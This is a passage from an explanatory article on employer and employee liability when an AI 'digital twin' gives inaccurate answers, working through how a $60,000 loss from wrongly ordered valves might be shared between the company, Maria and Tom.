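Employment lawyers who wrote about twins in 2026 mostly expect the employer to answer for them. Andrew Bratt, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, thinks it is probably straightforward to say who is responsible when a twin gives inaccurate information, because employers remain responsible for decisions in their workplaces. Anjali Malik, cited earlier on Bloor for her view that the employer will usually be liable, goes a little further. She told Mortgage Professional America that employers shouldn't expect AI to spread responsibility around, and that "If anything, it concentrates it."

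They are probably right about claims from outside. A customer or a visitor will sue the company because it has the money, and the company will find it hard to blame a program. But these are short predictions, not analyses of decided cases. They also don't cover whether an employer that has paid can recover from an employee, which is the problem in *Lister*, or what happens when nobody outside the company has lost anything.

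Stacks Law Firm's *Prevalence of AI use in the workplace*, an Australian commentary, warns that employees who use AI improperly can still face discipline or lose their jobs even where the employer bears the legal consequences. A company can give an employee a warning without having a claim for damages against them. If it had told Tom to check every rating against the data sheet and he ignored this, a warning would be reasonable even if he owed nothing. It would be unreasonable to discipline Maria for an answer she had never seen from a twin she hadn't asked for.

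Companies also have a practical reason to be careful about whom they punish when a twin is wrong. If they always punish the person it represents, employees will give their twins as little information as they can, and the answers will get worse. If they punish whoever believed the twin, staff will be afraid to use the software the company paid for and will go back to interrupting Maria.

### Who bears Tom's $60,000

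The company has already paid for the valves, so it bears the loss unless it can show that Maria or Tom owes it something. Reselling the valves would reduce any claim, but the full figure is simpler to work with.

| What happened | Maria set up the twin, with permission | The company imposed the twin |
|---|---|---|
| The twin misread a clear record, and neither Maria nor Tom was careless | The company bears $60,000. A strict subagent rule would charge it to Maria | The company bears $60,000 |
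| Maria knew that the twin misread ratings and told nobody | Maria may owe a substantial share | Maria may owe a smaller share, because the company ran the software |
| Tom ignored an instruction to check the data sheet | Tom may owe a share | Tom may owe a share |

The case in the first row matters most because it is probably the most common. Only the strict subagent rule would make Maria pay, and it should not apply to an employee who built a twin for her colleagues with her employer's permission. The company gained from the faster answers and could more easily have tested the software or required a second check on large orders. It can also absorb a $60,000 mistake far more easily than an engineer can.

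In the other two rows, the company's own conduct also matters. Suppose Maria kept quiet about earlier errors, Tom ignored the instruction to check, and the company had never tested the twin. In an American state that divides losses according to fault, a judge might put 50% of the blame on the company, 20% on Maria and 30% on Tom. The company could then recover $12,000 from her and $18,000 from him, and would bear the other $30,000. In California, it would first have to persuade the court that their negligence was culpable. An English company could sue each of them for breach of the duty recognised in *Lister*, though judging by the committee's findings, it probably wouldn't.

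Tom's position would be worse if he had been in the same situation as the Meta employee, who knew that a bot had written the answer and had a disclaimer in front of them. Meta had also apparently never told staff to rely on the agent's posts. If Tom had spent $60,000 relying on an answer like that, his employer could fairly ask why he hadn't opened the data sheet. But if the employer had told staff to get pressure ratings from Maria's twin, Tom did what it asked, and it should bear the loss.
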